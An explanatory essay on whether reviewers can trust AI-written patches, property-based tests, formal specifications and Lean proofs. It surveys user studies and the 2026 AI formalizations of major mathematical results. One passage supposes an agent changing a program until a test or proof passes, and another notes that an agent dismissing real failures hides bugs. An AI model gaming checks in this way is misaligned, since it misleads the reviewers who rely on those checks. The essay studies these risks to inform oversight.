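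Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled its results so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

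Their reasons included bugs in the main function and damage to other parts of the project, but also poor style and disregard for the project's conventions. Tests and theorems don't usually cover style, so a proof wouldn't have helped patches that failed for that reason. Studies that count only incorrect behaviour report much lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed validation were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of one system's 251 patches passed but were wrong.

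So the half that METR reports mostly measures how much maintainers want besides passing tests. METR also gave the models a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to the maintainer's comments and try again. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. About two weeks before METR published, OpenAI announced that it no longer used the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen its problems in training.

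Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from a project's history can be too strict, because their authors wanted to check one particular change and not every valid solution. But when maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for METR, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems.

### Property-based tests written by agents

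An AI agent that writes property-based tests can take many of its properties from the documentation instead of the code. In principle, this makes it less likely to mistake a bug for intended behaviour.

Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, each containing a property and an input that made it fail. Another model call scored the reports, and the researchers set aside the lowest fifth. They then drew 50 of the remaining reports at random and reviewed them by hand. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They later devised a better scoring scheme, and 18 of the 21 reports with a perfect score (86%) were valid.

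The agent cost $5.56 per report, from which the researchers estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. This assumes that the lowest fifth of reports contains the same share of valid reports as the rest. If it contained none, each valid bug would cost about $12.40, which is still cheap for a bug in popular software.

The researchers weren't experts in most of these packages, and they often disagreed. Before they discussed the reports, their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Maintainers know better what their package is for, so their verdicts are stronger evidence.

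Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) obtained such verdicts in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They ran the same agent, with a slightly changed prompt and newer models, on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers, and the remote login software OpenSSH. These programs are harder to test than Python functions because their inputs are database queries, configuration files or whole C programs, and a random string is almost never a valid input.

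They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs after the model's training data ended, which suggests that most of the 44 were real but means they weren't new. Of the other 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected three and not yet responded to 68. The confirmed bugs came from all ten programs. Maintainers may respond to the clearest reports first, so the 96% confirmation rate among the reports they had decided on (65 of 68) may not hold for the rest.

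Much of the agent's value came from the properties it tested. Naziri and colleagues compared it with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes. On the two compilers, MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC found four, and the agent found four others. But most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a tool that watches only for crashes can't detect. In 78% of the agent's tests, the documentation stated the property being tested, so a maintainer could usually look up the expected behavior.

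Property-based tests don't necessarily find more bugs than ordinary ones. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 16 faulty programs, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing both kinds of test. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 faults, including two that the other missed, so together they caught 13. The researchers had first removed incorrect tests, which would be harder for a reviewer who didn't have a known correct answer.

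Those 16 programs also show that small test suites can miss bugs. They were the official solutions to problems in HumanEval, a benchmark that averages fewer than eight tests per problem. When the researchers ran about 80 times as many tests, 21 of the 164 official solutions failed.

### Why a failure tells a reviewer more than a pass

One bug that Maaz and colleagues reported was in a function that splits a dictionary, a collection of named values, into smaller pieces. The agent tested whether combining the pieces gave back the original. The function kept returning the first piece, so splitting a dictionary with entries `a` and `b` into single entries would return `a` twice. A reviewer can run this in a few seconds and see that `b` is missing, without having to trust the model, understand how it found the input, or read the function. Hypothesis makes this check easier by shrinking a failing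 input to a smaller one that still fails.

A failing input shows what the program does, but someone still has to decide whether it should do that. The agent tested a function in the `python-dateutil` package that computes the date of Easter, reasonably assuming that Easter falls on a Sunday. In some years the function returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars, though they admitted it was confusing. Disagreements about what a program should do may explain much of the low agreement between the two reviewers, who always had a failing input to examine.

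When an agent reports no bugs, a reviewer has much less evidence to judge by. The program may be correct, the property may have been too weak, as when a sorting test checks only the order of the output, or the inputs may have missed the fault. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and if a fault affects 1% of the inputs it generates, all 100 will pass 37% of the time.

Generating the right inputs can be difficult. One function in the machine-learning library JAX averages numbers across groups of devices and requires every device to be in exactly one group. Random groupings almost never satisfy this, so the agent had to write a generator that first gave each device a group label. Some behaviour is also hard to observe. A test had to exceed one of the limits of the scheduling program cronie before it could reveal how cronie reads a line of its configuration.

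When the agent reports no bugs, its instructions make that even weaker evidence that the code is correct. It must leave out some valid inputs if it can't include them all without also including invalid ones, and it must revise a test if it decides that a failure is a false alarm. Both rules spare maintainers bad reports. But if the agent wrongly dismisses a real failure, the revised test passes and the reviewer never hears about the bug. Risking missed bugs to avoid bad reports is sensible for a tool that looks for bugs in other people's software, but it is a poor choice for an agent that has to justify its own code.

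A proof of the same property would cover every input and leave the agent no failures to dismiss, but the reviewer would still have to read the property and notice what is missing.

No published experiment seems to have measured how well developers judge properties they didn't write for property-based tests. *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (2026) comes close, but its ten participants wrote properties and didn't judge anyone else's. The writer of a property already knows what they want to check, whereas a reviewer has to work out what someone else's formula allows. The nearest evidence on reading comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which studied single postconditions and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

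## Experiments on reading assertions and formal specifications

A proof helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell whether its theorem states the property they want proved. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues tested a closely related skill by asking 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge postconditions that language models had written.

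### Judging postconditions in Python

The researchers took 26 short functions from HumanEval and paired each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. Participants saw a function's code, its description and one of the two postconditions, and said whether the postcondition described the function's behaviour correctly. They were to assume the code was correct. Each participant judged ten postconditions and spent about two minutes on each.

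| | Correct postcondition | Incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately (%) | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| Mean time when the answer was right (seconds) | 103.4 | 123.0 |
| Mean time when the answer was wrong (seconds) | 108.4 | 97.1 |

Participants did no better at catching incorrect postconditions than if they had guessed, which would have caught half of them, and they didn't notice. Their average confidence stayed close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the postcondition was correct or incorrect and whether their answer was right or wrong.

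Suppose 10% of the postconditions an AI system writes are incorrect, and a reviewer performs as these participants did, approving 51% of the incorrect ones and 74% of the correct ones. The review would reduce the share of incorrect postconditions from 10% to 7% among those approved. About five in six of the rejected postconditions would be correct.

Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study explanations, and the gap between correct and incorrect postconditions surprised them. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

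### Two lists with a repeated number

The widest gap was for a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. For `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` it returns `[2, 3]`. In the postconditions, `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the result. This is the correct one:

```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
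```

The first half requires every returned element to occur in both lists. The second half requires the result to be in order and free of repeats, because `set` removes repeats. This is the incorrect one:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

It goes through the first list and keeps each value that also occurs in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. Once sorted, the values it kept must equal the result.

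Of the participants who saw the correct postcondition, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error. The incorrect postcondition fails when the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`, but the postcondition compares this with `[1, 1]` because it keeps both 1s from the first list. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` looks as if it prevents repeats, but it counts them in the result, not in the list that the postcondition is building.

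Trying an example or two may not reveal that the postcondition is wrong. It holds for both examples in the function's description, because neither has a repeated number in the first list.

The exact percentages for this function are weak evidence. They appear to come from small groups, since they fit 12 people out of 13 and one out of ten, and the researchers singled out the function because its gap was the largest. Participants did the opposite for another function, `match_parens`, where 82% caught the incorrect postcondition and only 18% recognised the correct one. The averages over all 26 functions are much more reliable.

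### Too strict and too weak

In this experiment, a "correct" postcondition never rejects a right result, but it may accept wrong ones. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies both the correct and the incorrect postconditions for `common`. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the empty list is the only result that satisfies the incorrect postcondition, because a result with one 1 would need two, and a result with two would need none.

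Programmers can use a postcondition as the oracle in a property-based test or, translated into Dafny or Lean, as the specification for a proof. Poor judgment of postconditions therefore undermines both kinds of evidence. If the program is right, though, testing or attempting a proof will usually expose a postcondition that is too strict. Hypothesis would probably soon generate a list with a repeated number and report a failure, and an attempt to prove that the function meets the postcondition would fail. The danger is that an agent might respond by changing the program until the test passes or the proof succeeds, which could produce a version of `common` that returns nothing for repeated numbers.

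A postcondition that is too weak gives no such warning, so for proofs it matters more whether people notice what is missing. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For the correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with a measure of how many artificial bugs each postcondition would detect. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers can tell stronger postconditions from weaker ones, but a correlation that low shows only a slight tendency to do so. A reviewer couldn't rely on it to reject a specification that the empty list satisfies.

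### Explanations and experience

Each participant saw some postconditions with explanatory comments in English and others without comments. The researchers found no significant benefit from the comments, even those that matched the postcondition exactly, although they had expected good comments to help. Participants spent 11 to 20 seconds longer on a postcondition when it had a comment of any kind.

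Incomplete comments seemed to do harm. One for `common` described the result as sorted and containing shared elements but left out that it has no repeats. Participants were right less often with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037), and were more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). The loss of accuracy is the less certain finding, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

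*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assertions translated into English comments help people understand programs. A language model wrote C programs and assertions about them, and automatic tools checked the assertions on versions of the programs whose loops ran at most five times. The assertions that passed were translated into comments. Crowdworkers then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs. On eight of the questions, more people answered correctly when they had the comments, and on one question accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

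Each question was about something stated in a comment, so people could often find the answer by reading the comments. Wu and colleagues also showed people only assertions that had passed the check. Their result suggests that true statements help people understand a program. But reviewers of AI-written specifications also have to recognize false statements, and the Python experiment suggests that people struggle to do this.

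Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy on the Python postconditions. With 86 participants, they could have missed a modest effect, but a team can't assume that its senior engineers won't make the same mistakes.

### How programmers reached their verdicts

Ten other programmers each judged five postconditions while thinking aloud. Most often they began by reading the English description and checking it against the code. They then compared the parts of the postcondition with the requirements one by one, traced its logic, tried examples that should pass or fail, or went by intuition. Seven of the 12 judgments that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

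Comparing part by part works well when a requirement is plainly missing. One participant quickly saw that a postcondition did not require all the inputs to be integers. The method is weaker when every requirement has a plausible counterpart, as in the incorrect postcondition for `common`, where the count seems to handle repeats.

A counterexample proves a postcondition incorrect, but participants seldom looked for one until they were already suspicious. They used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a doubt they already had. In the main experiment, people who caught an incorrect postcondition took 26 seconds longer than people who accepted one, perhaps because they stopped to confirm their suspicion. If so, telling reviewers to slow down won't help much unless they spend the extra time looking for counterexamples.

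### Specifications of behaviour over time

Engineers who build robots and other continuously running systems often write specifications in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if such a specification guarantees what they want. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods.

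The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to fetch a flag and carry it home without getting too close to the red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting position and a specification of the robot's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. An invented specification in the same style is:

G[0,20] (distance to red ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,20] (at the flag)

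G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", here within the first 20 steps. Many winning plans satisfy this formula, but it doesn't guarantee a win, because a plan in which the robot reaches the flag and stays there also satisfies it.

Participants judged whether each specification was valid, invalid because no plan satisfied it, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. On average they were right 45% of the time. That is better than picking one of the three answers at random, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

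Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The Python programmers who accepted a postcondition without looking for a counterexample may have made a similar mistake.

Siu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy, and they don't report separate scores for novices and experts. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though with so few people the study could have missed a modest difference. Experts also may not practise this task, since writing rules and finding ways around them are different skills.

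Replacing the symbols with indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants preferred the English version. Unfamiliar notation does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance in a follow-up, also titled *STL*, with 55 participants and a simpler game. Some participants had to draw example plans before answering, and the software checked some of these participants' plans against the specification. Each question had two possible answers. Participants who drew no plans were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who drew plans without the check and 67% for those who had it. The differences were not significant, and drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent.

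The exercise may have misled people. To answer that a specification was valid, they had to draw three plans that satisfied it and won, but other plans that satisfied it could still lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead find awkward cases and show them to the reader, much like the checks Lahiri describes.

### What "until" promises

Judging a whole specification is hard partly because the reader has to imagine every behaviour it allows. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested a more basic skill, understanding a short formula in temporal logic. The project began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience spotted it.

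The participants were students from a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. They translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| English into formula | 47 | 28 | 47 |

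Reading formulas was easier than writing them for every group, which is encouraging if AI systems write the specifications. But these formulas were only a few symbols long, and the researchers still misread about one in seven.

Many of the students' mistakes involved "until". For a panel with a red and a green light, the formula `Red until Green` requires, in this logic, that the green light come on at some point and that the red light stay on up to then. The formula is therefore false if the red light stays on forever and the green light never comes on, but half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 misread it as allowing that case. This is a natural reading in everyday English, where someone can say "I'll wait here until the bus comes" without promising that a bus will come.

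The mistake matters most when the formula is one of a theorem's assumptions. For example, a proof might show that a web server works correctly, assuming that each request stays open until the database replies. In the formula, "until" means that a reply always comes, so the proof doesn't cover a database that never replies. A reader who takes "until" in its everyday sense will think it does.

Researchers also wrote formulas that were too weak. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", some wrote a formula meaning that the red light is on at some point and stays off afterwards. That formula also allows the light to flash five times and then stay off, because the last flash satisfies it.

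People were better at judging single cases. Greenman and colleagues showed people a formula and one sequence of lights, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. About 11% of 728 answers revealed a misunderstanding. The comparison is rough because the tasks used different formulas, but it is consistent with the idea that a concrete example is easier to judge than a general statement.

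### Reading Lean and Dafny

Dafny's postconditions are close relatives of the Python ones. Here are two ways to specify the elements that `common` returns:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in ret ==> x in l1 && x in l2
ensures forall x :: x in ret <==> x in l1 && x in l2
```

The first line has the same gap as the Dafny specification that Lahiri discusses, so the empty list satisfies it. The second differs by one character and requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists, so nothing can be missing. Formal specifications often use implications, the "if … then" that `==>` expresses. In the Python experiment, participants tended to do worse on postconditions that contained an implication, though Kaufman and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

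People may do worse with real formal specifications, because most programmers know Python far better than Dafny or Lean, and because real specifications often depend on definitions in other files. On the other hand, the participants spent two minutes on each postcondition for a $12 gift card, while an engineer who approves the main theorem about a payment system might spend a day on it. The postconditions in the experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and half were incorrect. Current models presumably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking.

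Studies of people using Dafny and similar tools have mostly not tested whether readers catch errors in specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had seven master's students write Dafny specifications with and without AI help. *SpecSyn* (2026) asked people to rate the clarity and accuracy of specifications for C programs. They rated the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but a high rating doesn't show that the rater would have caught an error.

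The closest data for Lean come from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers judge whether 59 machine translations of textbook statements into Lean were faithful. Two reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations, depending on the pair. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, but each disagreement means that one reviewer was wrong or the question was unclear.

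In one disagreement, two reviewers rejected and one accepted a Lean statement that a map between algebraic structures never sends two different elements to the same element. The statement omitted that the map respects the structures' operations, because the map's type in Lean already guarantees this.

Careful reading can find errors in Lean specifications. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one researcher experienced in Lean compared 300 program specifications and their code with English descriptions, component by component. Each reported error needed a test case that exposed it. The review found errors in 21 problems, and a later proof attempt found one in another. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found mistakes in the statements for 11 of 50 papers after people had already reviewed those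 statements.

Counterexamples seem to be as useful in Lean as in Python. *AI4SLT* (2026), which presents a Lean library for statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of checking by AI until a person constructed counterexamples. It recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

A direct experiment on how well engineers read Lean specifications is still at the planning stage. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with five specifications, including the access rules of a network router, each written in Lean, in a second formal language and in ordinary mathematical notation. It would show which notation people read best, but not how well they judge a theorem compared with a test suite for the same program, because it includes no software tests.

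## How people review proofs, written by humans and by machines

Someone who reviews a program with a Lean proof can read only the theorem statement and let Lean check the proof. For most of history, mathematicians had no such checker and had to read the proof as well. Research on how well mathematicians check proofs gives a baseline for judging whether to leave the checking to a machine.

### How mathematicians decide that an argument is valid

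For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs. Besides checking each line against the rules of logic, they constructed their own rigorous proofs of some steps, settled for informal arguments for others, and sometimes tried examples. A reader checking the claim that n² + n is always even could factor the expression as n(n + 1) and note that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Or they could try 1, 2 and 3, get 2, 6 and 12, and read on.

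Checking examples often exposes a false general claim quickly, although it can't prove a true one. The programmers who judged Python postconditions seldom looked for a counterexample until they were suspicious. Weber also found that mathematicians read an argument differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician wrote it. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the author's reputation.

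*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments on whether an expert's name makes an argument more persuasive. In one of the arguments used, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers concluded that the decimal expansion of π almost certainly contains a million sevens in a row, because the digits look random and an endless random sequence would contain such a run. This is a good reason to believe the claim, but it isn't a proof. Both students and research mathematicians found arguments more persuasive in some situations when an expert's name was attached. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name matters only if the reader is already unsure about the argument.

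If the word "verified" works like a famous name, it will most influence readers who can't follow the proof. The comparison is imperfect, because acceptance by Lean's kernel is much better evidence than a reputation.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. A Lean proof leaves no such reasons unstated, so the kernel can check every step.

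Even experts who read carefully can disagree. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians one short argument from undergraduate calculus. It starts from the standard formula for the integral of a power of x, with the constant chosen conveniently:

∫ x^k dx = (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) + c, for k ≠ −1

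As k approaches −1, the fraction on the right approaches ln x. The conclusion, that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c, is true for positive x. But the argument depends on the limit of the integrals being the integral of the limit. That isn't true in general, and the argument includes no reason why it is true here.

About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument as a valid proof. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they had a different idea of how much a proof may leave out, and had not just overlooked a flaw.

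Lean would settle this dispute, because it would reject the argument until somebody proved the missing step. The disagreement shows that expert approval is a less uniform standard than it sounds, although one short argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree about proofs in their own field.

### Students who could not read Lean

Lean checked the work of the 23 students in *LeanSide*, but none of them knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof in it. Many code reviewers would have the same problem with a proof.

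The students were taking an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A language model translated each step into a Lean statement and tried to prove it. The tool then translated the statement back into English so the student could compare it with the original. It also put a green mark next to each step that Lean had accepted.

When students were unsure of a proof and the tool marked all of it as verified, their confidence did not rise immediately. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, said, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising." The student became more confident only after comparing each step with its translation and reading a note about details missing from the step they had doubted. Other students followed the same pattern.

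The researchers probably encouraged this by asking, after every round of feedback, whether each translation represented what the student had meant. Students working alone might not have checked. The researchers also describe individual cases instead of reporting average confidence before and after, so it is hard to know how large the rise was.

The students had good reason to check, because experts who reviewed the sessions found that the translation had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). The most common cause was a small slip by the student. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices whose shapes don't fit. Lean can't express that product in the usual way, so the language model silently repaired the step. Lean then verified the repaired version, and the student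 saw a green mark next to the incorrect step.

Students noticed most of these changes, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the steps whose meaning had changed and 87% of those the tool had translated faithfully. The Python programmers caught only 49% of incorrect postconditions. The students had an easier task because they compared two statements in familiar language, one of which they had written. People who read AI-written specifications usually have neither advantage.

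In three cases students missed a changed meaning and wasted a round of revision each time. They tended to look first at the steps with error messages, and a green mark drew their attention away from a step that needed it. The tool also gave assumptions a green mark, because students were free to assume anything. Once it misclassified an incorrect step as a fact the student was repeating, and accepted the step without having Lean check it.

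The researchers showed each student some of the Lean code at the end of the session. Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know that the code existed, but that they learned nothing they needed from reading it. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind". Trusting a proof checker this way is understandable, but the code would have reassured them just as much if its statements had been wrong.

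The other three students learned something from the comments in the code. One discovered that Lean had verified a step for a trivial reason, because both sides of the equation came to zero. Another discovered that the prover had justified a step, which also counted as verified, by using the conclusion of the whole proof.

### What people want to keep for themselves

People who write Lean can use an AI system without trusting it much. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about what they wanted from AI, 19 wanted it to automate core parts of formalization (translating mathematics into a language such as Lean). Only 11 mentioned wanting it to help discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep control of the strategy or the creative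 work, and four never wanted to use AI.

Among those who used AI, the main complaint was unreliability, which 73.3% reported sometimes or always, but they kept using it. One participant in a follow-up experiment explained that wrong formalizations were still useful because they pointed to library definitions the participant hadn't considered. A bad suggestion for a proof mostly wastes time, since Lean rejects it, but Lean may accept a bad theorem statement.

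In the experiment, seven people with some knowledge of Lean each formalized six theorems and their proofs, three with any tools they liked and three without AI. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Allowing any tools raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no clear effect on time, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction.

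Five of the seven people did most of the work themselves and used AI to complete lines or find existing theorems. One person with limited experience left nearly everything to AI and solved only one problem. We can't tell from one case how much of that result came from delegating and how much from inexperience. The tools they used are also older than the AI agents that now write whole formalizations.

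In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), Carreira, Silva and colleagues had master's students solve two program verification exercises in Dafny, one with ChatGPT and one without. The students did significantly better with ChatGPT, but how much they gained depended on the quality of their prompts. These results are only indirect evidence about trust, because a student can doubt everything ChatGPT writes and still submit it once Dafny accepts it. Doing so is reasonable if the teacher supplied the specification and riskier if ChatGPT did.

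### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long.

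In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a simplified version of that proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need about 150 days to read them all.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for the project except the one-line statement of the goal. A statement equivalent to it looks like this:

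```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The four conditions in brackets are that a, b and c are positive and that n is greater than 2. The rest is the conclusion that the equation fails. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this against the theorem in the history books, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparisons. The comparator tool also confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib.

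Nobody needs to examine the 29,511 intermediate theorems to believe the final one. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which saved work by catching several false ones early, but the final result didn't depend on these checks.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, reviewed the result and said that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". He can't have read every line, so he must have relied on software for most of that judgment. Lean, the comparator and the independent checker nanoda all accepted the proof.

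Using more than one checker turned out to be sensible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a short, bogus proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since patched it. Claude's proof is very unlikely to depend on such a trick, but at 13 million lines it is far too long for a person to search for one, so other checkers have to do it.

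Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case for trust because mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that people learn nothing about mathematics from the formalization, but everything about what formalization can now do. Within days, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, said that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir".

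### Believing new results before anyone understands them

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than a standard method guarantees is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Experts had no earlier human proof of the conjecture to rely on.

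The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about it the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He was "pretty sure that it's a proof" and pointed to the Lean version. He added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Only some of the 372 results came with a Lean version, so the others lacked the evidence he cited for this one.

Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years and began reading the paper that evening. She found it so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. In messages Aaronson quotes, she complains that much of it is unclear and doesn't seem to make sense. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She soon saw that the proof introduces a strange new code, and she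 still suspects that the result can be proved with a more natural one. Such a paper from a human author might have made experts doubt the result, but with a Lean proof available, Aaronson treated the bad writing as an obstacle to understanding it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell on October 26. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition mentions three variables. The hypothesis said that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's AI-written paper gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

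2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves a constant times log log n / √(log n). This tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, and the hypothesis is false.

Two days later, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Two researchers had already posted simpler proofs, and he recommended that people who wanted to understand the proof start with Ryan O'Donnell's. In a post that was on the blog's front page on November 1, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) assume at the start that the new proofs are correct, then discuss other matters.

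It isn't clear how much of Fortnow's confidence came from Lean. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had published theirs. The Unique Games proof is a clearer example of trust in Lean, because nobody had offered a second proof or a readable explanation when Aaronson wrote about it.

The Lean proofs also didn't match the published papers exactly. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slightly slower running time than its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) emphasizes this difference more, describing the Lean version as a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. It is weaker, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Anyone who needs the exact running time in the paper has to rely on the paper's own argument for it.

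Novaknown also quotes an acknowledgment in Anthropic's paper that only AI models checked whether the printed proof matches the Lean version. If the Lean theorem correctly expresses the claim that the hypothesis is false, the Lean proof establishes that claim even if the printed proof differs. A mismatch would still matter to people who read the paper to learn how the proof works, because they would be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

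The Lean theorem is harder to judge than Fermat's because an expert has to know how its definitions represent a 3-SAT problem, an algorithm and the algorithm's running time. An error in any of these definitions could change the meaning of the theorem without making the proof fail. Audits of formal statements give some idea of how often that happens.

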